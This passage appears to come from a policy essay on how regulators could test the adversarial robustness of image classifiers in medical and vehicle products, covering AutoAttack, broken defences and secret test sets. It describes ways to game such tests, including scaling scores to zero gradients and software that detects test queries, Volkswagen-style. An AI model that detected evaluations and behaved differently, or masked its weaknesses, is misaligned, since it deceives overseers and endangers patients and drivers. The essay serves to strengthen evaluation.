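The maker of that device, IDx-DR, had to report how many patients' images the software could grade and how often it was right. In the trial that supported the application, it gave a result for 96% of patients whose photographs human experts could grade. Conditions in ordinary clinics can be much worse. When Google tried its eye-screening software in clinics in Thailand, it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received in the first six months, according to the company's 2020 field study. Nurses there often had to take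 the photographs in rooms they could not darken.

The 4% figure counts patients, while the 21% figure counts images. If each eye had a 21% chance of rejection, independently of the other, 38% of patients would have at least one rejected photograph. The true share is probably lower, since a dark pupil or a bright room tends to spoil both photographs. Even so, the gap between 4% and 21% is a reason not to judge how often a product refuses images from a trial with trained staff and good equipment.

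Even when refusing a poor photograph is the right response, the patient has to come back or travel to a specialist, and some patients never do. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom need treatment. A strict setting refuses 20% of patients and finds 90% of the disease in the rest. A looser setting refuses 5% and finds 88% of the disease in the rest. In both cases, four in ten of the refused patients never see a specialist.

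| Setting | Ill patients refused | Lost after refusal | Missed by the software | Total undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Looser | 5 | 2 | 11 | 13 |

The strict setting has higher reported accuracy on graded images but leaves more people untreated. If every refused patient saw a specialist, 8 people would go undetected under the strict setting and 11 under the looser one. The better threshold depends on what happens to patients after a refusal, which laboratory tests on images cannot show. A test that rewards software for refusing strange images could push makers towards the strict setting everywhere, including in clinics where it does more harm.

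## Whether the test stays valid once manufacturers know it

Manufacturers will design their products to pass any test that decides whether they can sell them. Some of their changes will improve safety, and others will only raise the score. How easily a manufacturer can raise the score without improving safety depends largely on whether the laboratory reuses stored test images or makes new ones for each product.

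With a stored set of test images, every product labels the same pictures, so two laboratories testing the same product should report the same score, and buyers can compare products directly. But a manufacturer that obtains the pictures can add them to its training data, and a network that has memorised 1,000 attacked photographs may be as easy to fool as before with 1,000 new ones. Retraining on a stored set did not protect the CT quality checker, and retraining on unrecognisable images did not protect Nguyen and colleagues' digit reader.

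If the laboratory generates new attack images for each product, the manufacturer cannot train the product on them in advance, but a high score may mean only that the attack method was poorly suited to that product.

### Stored images favour unusual designs

Keeping a stored set of test images secret would stop manufacturers from memorising it, but the set would still be harder for some designs than for others. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023), images made on convolutional networks often fooled other convolutional networks and worked least well on transformers. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports a similar pattern with some exceptions. In one exception, images made on one network in the Big Transfer family fooled another member of that family only about a quarter of the time.

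Suppose a laboratory makes its stored set by attacking a convolutional network and sets the pass mark at 60%. It tests two invented products, both of which label 90% of the original photographs correctly:

| Product | Correct on the stored set | Correct under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|
| A, a convolutional network | 50% | 45% |
| B, a transformer | 80% | 20% |

System B passes the test and system A fails, although direct attacks succeed against B far more often than against A. B passes only because it differs from the network the laboratory attacked to make the test images.

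The laboratory could build its set from a dozen networks of different designs, but the images might still not fool a new design. How a network was trained also matters, though the evidence on this is hard to reconcile. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, found that images made on attack-resistant networks seldom fooled ordinary ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks are the best source of images that fool others, whatever the design. A laboratory therefore can't easily predict which products will look safer than they are when tested on its stored set.

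*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four classifiers that resist small changes well. It used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers labelled differently, and sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures built against it, and 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures built against the other three.

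Part of this gap is unavoidable, because when two classifiers disagree and a person must side with one of them, the classifiers' agreement with people has to average 50%. Still, none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. Reznik and colleagues warn that testing a classifier only on images built against other classifiers may miss its failures.

A stored set can also be unfair to the network used to build it. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied language tests that researchers had made harder with the help of a model. The choice of that model could change how the tested models ranked, and smaller experiments suggested that such tests lowered its own score the most. A manufacturer could reasonably object if the laboratory had used its product to make the test images.

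### Twenty of twenty-two defences

New attacks avoid these problems only if they are good attacks, and research on defences shows that they often weren't. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof.

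Seven of the nine defences worked by spoiling the gradient that an attack follows. A defence might, for example, round the pixel values before classifying the image. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so the attack can't use it to find harmful changes, even though they still exist. Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real defence but replaced the step that spoiled the gradient with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Because rounding barely changes an image, the approximate gradient was accurate enough to guide the attack. For defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences both used adversarial training.

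Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests often missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 of the newer defences they had chosen to represent a range of strategies. Almost all of these defences had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their developers, who had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed only known techniques, applied more carefully.

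Across the two studies, attackers fully broke 19 of 22 published defences and partly broke another. The defences were not a random sample, but expert reviewers had accepted every one for a major conference. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a robustness score from an attack that the manufacturer designed.

### AutoAttack and the 2026 leaderboard

Few laboratories could carry out a research project on every product. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a standard test that takes less work, called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and reports worst-case robustness across them. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes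 random changes and needs no gradient.

The two gradient attacks use different losses, because the usual loss is easy to defeat. Take the sign reader from the introduction, with scores of 4, 2 and 1, and multiply every score by 100. Its answers stay the same, but its confidence in "stop" is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes zero. A manufacturer could pass a naive test this way with one line of code. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides one gap between scores by another:

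loss = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the sign reader this is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The problem occurs in practice on one published network, where the version of the attack with the usual loss left accuracy at 79.67%, while the four attacks together cut it to 40.22%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. Accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Its published figure came from an attack that used 36,000 steps per image, while AutoAttack used at most about 1,900 steps and 5,000 black-box queries.

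Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard, RobustBench, which excludes models that have zero gradients, answer at random, or solve an optimisation problem for each image. They also added a warning for cases where Square Attack finds failures that the gradient attacks missed, because an attack with less information shouldn't do better. One flagged model had a published accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.40%.

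A regulator could adopt RobustBench's exclusions, but they would bar some legitimate designs, such as randomised smoothing. RobustBench's organisers accept outside adaptive attacks as a supplement, though they write on its website that such attacks "cannot be standardized by definition".

The best scores are still far from perfect. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports both the leaderboard results and the best ordinary accuracy on record, which this table combines. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

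| Images and limit on each pixel value | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

No listed model would reach a pass mark of 70% on ImageNet. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and AutoAttack has been public since 2020, so developers have had years to tune their models to it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even small changes to images remain a "largely unsolved" problem and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They consider language models harder to evaluate, because nobody can define a harmful answer as exactly as a wrong label, and people still find better attacks than automated searches do. Vision-language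 models that describe scans in free text could be hard to evaluate for the same reasons.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents free software that comes close to a ready-made conformity test. The software screens a model, attacks it under several distance measures, and compares the results with thresholds to give a pass or a fail. The screening measures how far apart the network places different classes, relative to the spread within each class, and takes about 12 seconds of processor time, compared with 360 for AutoAttack. On ten leaderboard models, it ranked 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order as AutoAttack.

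The validation is weak. Talluri chose the cut-offs for the screening measure using the same ten models, and set the threshold for spotting spoiled gradients so that it would catch 92% of a dozen known cases. Neither choice tests how well the software would work on new products. The main check for spoiled gradients looks for large gradients, so it would miss a network whose gradients had rounded to zero, though the software's other checks might catch it. Because the screening involves no attack, a manufacturer could score well by training a network to separate its classes widely, without making it any harder to fool. The software may be useful for deciding which products to examine first, but not for approving them.

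### Face recognition and Volkswagen

Face recognition already has a working model for secret tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run its current testing programme since 2017. Developers submit compiled software, and the institute runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers never see, including visa and police pictures. The institute publishes the error rates and limits how often each developer may submit.

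That limit matters because a product that falls short of the pass mark can still pass by luck if it is tested enough times. Suppose a product's true score is 58%, the pass mark is 60%, and the laboratory draws 1,000 new photographs for each attempt. The product has about a one in ten chance of passing any single attempt, but about a two in three chance of passing at least one of ten.

Face recognition is easier to test, however, because the institute measures errors on real photographs, and the same stored pictures are fair to every product. The institute also sets no pass mark, and developers may submit prototypes that they don't sell. For vehicles and medical devices, a laboratory could keep the original photographs secret, publish the attack method, and attack the version on sale. Manufacturers would know what kind of robustness they needed without knowing which pictures to memorise.

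Keeping a test secret does not help if the product can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position. The test procedure was public and laboratories could repeat it precisely, which also made it easy to recognise. The cars ran their emission controls fully during the test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess by driving cars fitted with portable instruments, and the company admitted the deception in 2015.

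An image test would be even easier to recognise, because an attack sends thousands of nearly identical pictures in a row, which a camera on a moving car never does. The software could then switch to a slower, more robust classifier or refuse to answer. A manufacturer might build this in without intending to cheat, since blocking repeated queries is a sensible defence for an online service. But an attacker may be able to make a road-sign sticker that fools a car without ever querying that car, so this defence would raise the test score without protecting the driver.

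Laboratories can make it harder for a product to detect the test and behave differently during it. They can buy products anonymously, mix attacked images with ordinary ones, and compare the product's speed and refusal rate in the test with its records from normal use. They can also print some of the successful attacks and show them to the product's own camera. Europe responded to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests in a similar way, by adding tests on the road.

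### What the remedies cost

A secret test set becomes less useful as manufacturers learn from each result, so the laboratory has to replace it. Collecting and labelling new scans is expensive, and the new set may be harder than the old one, as happened when researchers built a new test set for ImageNet. The laboratory can correct for the difference in difficulty by running several reference models on both sets. If their average score falls from 62% to 58%, it can lower the pass mark by four points. It can also publish the retired set so that manufacturers can check the labels and challenge past results.

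Every test also needs a limit on the attacker's effort. A limit on computing time keeps costs predictable but, like a failure rate per second, favours slow products. With 60 seconds per image, the laboratory can query a product 6,000 times if each answer takes a hundredth of a second, but only 600 times if each takes a tenth. The test can avoid this by fixing the number of queries and gradient steps, and separately limiting how slow a product may be. Adaptive attacks also need a limit on expert time, say 20 working days per product, which would be expensive for a small device maker.

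AI agents may reduce that expense. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which agents broke 75% of simplified defences but only 13% of those in real research code, though a stronger model broke 21% of the latter. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated may not hold much longer.

White-box access would let an accredited laboratory find gradient masking and hidden test modes. It would also create a risk of theft, because anyone who copies the weights can copy the product and prepare attacks on it. The laboratory could instead run its attack software at the manufacturer's premises and check that the weights there match those in the product on sale. A carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier may have no right to give access, so a rule requiring access would have to bind the supplier too.

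The laboratory should also be able to switch off any randomness in the product. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends that defences avoid randomness wherever possible. If a random defence independently stops each attempt 70% of the time, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

A pass applies only to the software the laboratory tested. Rando and colleagues report that companies update language models without notice, so nobody knows which version a published result refers to. Cars and scan readers also receive updates, and a full adaptive test of each one could delay an urgent safety fix by weeks. A less demanding rule would require the automated attacks after every retraining and a new adaptive attack only when the manufacturer changes the network's design or its defences. The manufacturer would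 have to report such changes honestly, and the regulator would need to check a sample of updates.

### Testing the test

Before a regulator relies on a pass mark, it could commission a study of the test, including how closely laboratories agree. Suppose five laboratories test the same 20 products. If repeated runs in one laboratory vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and laboratories differ from each other with a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.1 points. A product that averages 62% would then fail a 60% pass mark at about one laboratory in six.

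Laboratories may agree only because they all missed the same weakness, so the organisers should also include some products with hidden flaws, such as inflated scores, a rounding step or a switch that detects repeated queries, and count how many each laboratory finds. The 20 broken defences are a good source of such flaws, although the organisers would have to disguise them.

Another part of the study would repeat the attack on each product. When Croce and Hein tested nine randomised models five times each, the standard deviation ranged from 0.03 to 0.85 points, which is small enough for most pass marks. But a stable score can still be far too high, as the fall from 18.50% to 7.40% showed. The study should also double the number of steps and restarts, then double it again. If the score keeps falling, the official test uses too few steps or restarts.

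The most informative part would come after the official test. A separate team would attack the products that passed, using methods that are outside the published standard and that manufacturers had no chance to prepare for. Talluri's results suggest that scores could drop sharply. When the ten leaderboard models were attacked under several distance measures, each model's worst score averaged 23.5 points below its score under the usual measure, though some of the attacks were allowed to make very large changes. If the team broke none of 30 approved products, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence that the team would break fewer than about 10% of similar products.

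The regulator should repeat this comparison every year. If official scores rise by 15 points while scores against the unpublished attacks rise by only two, manufacturers are mostly tuning their systems to the test, and the standard needs new attacks.
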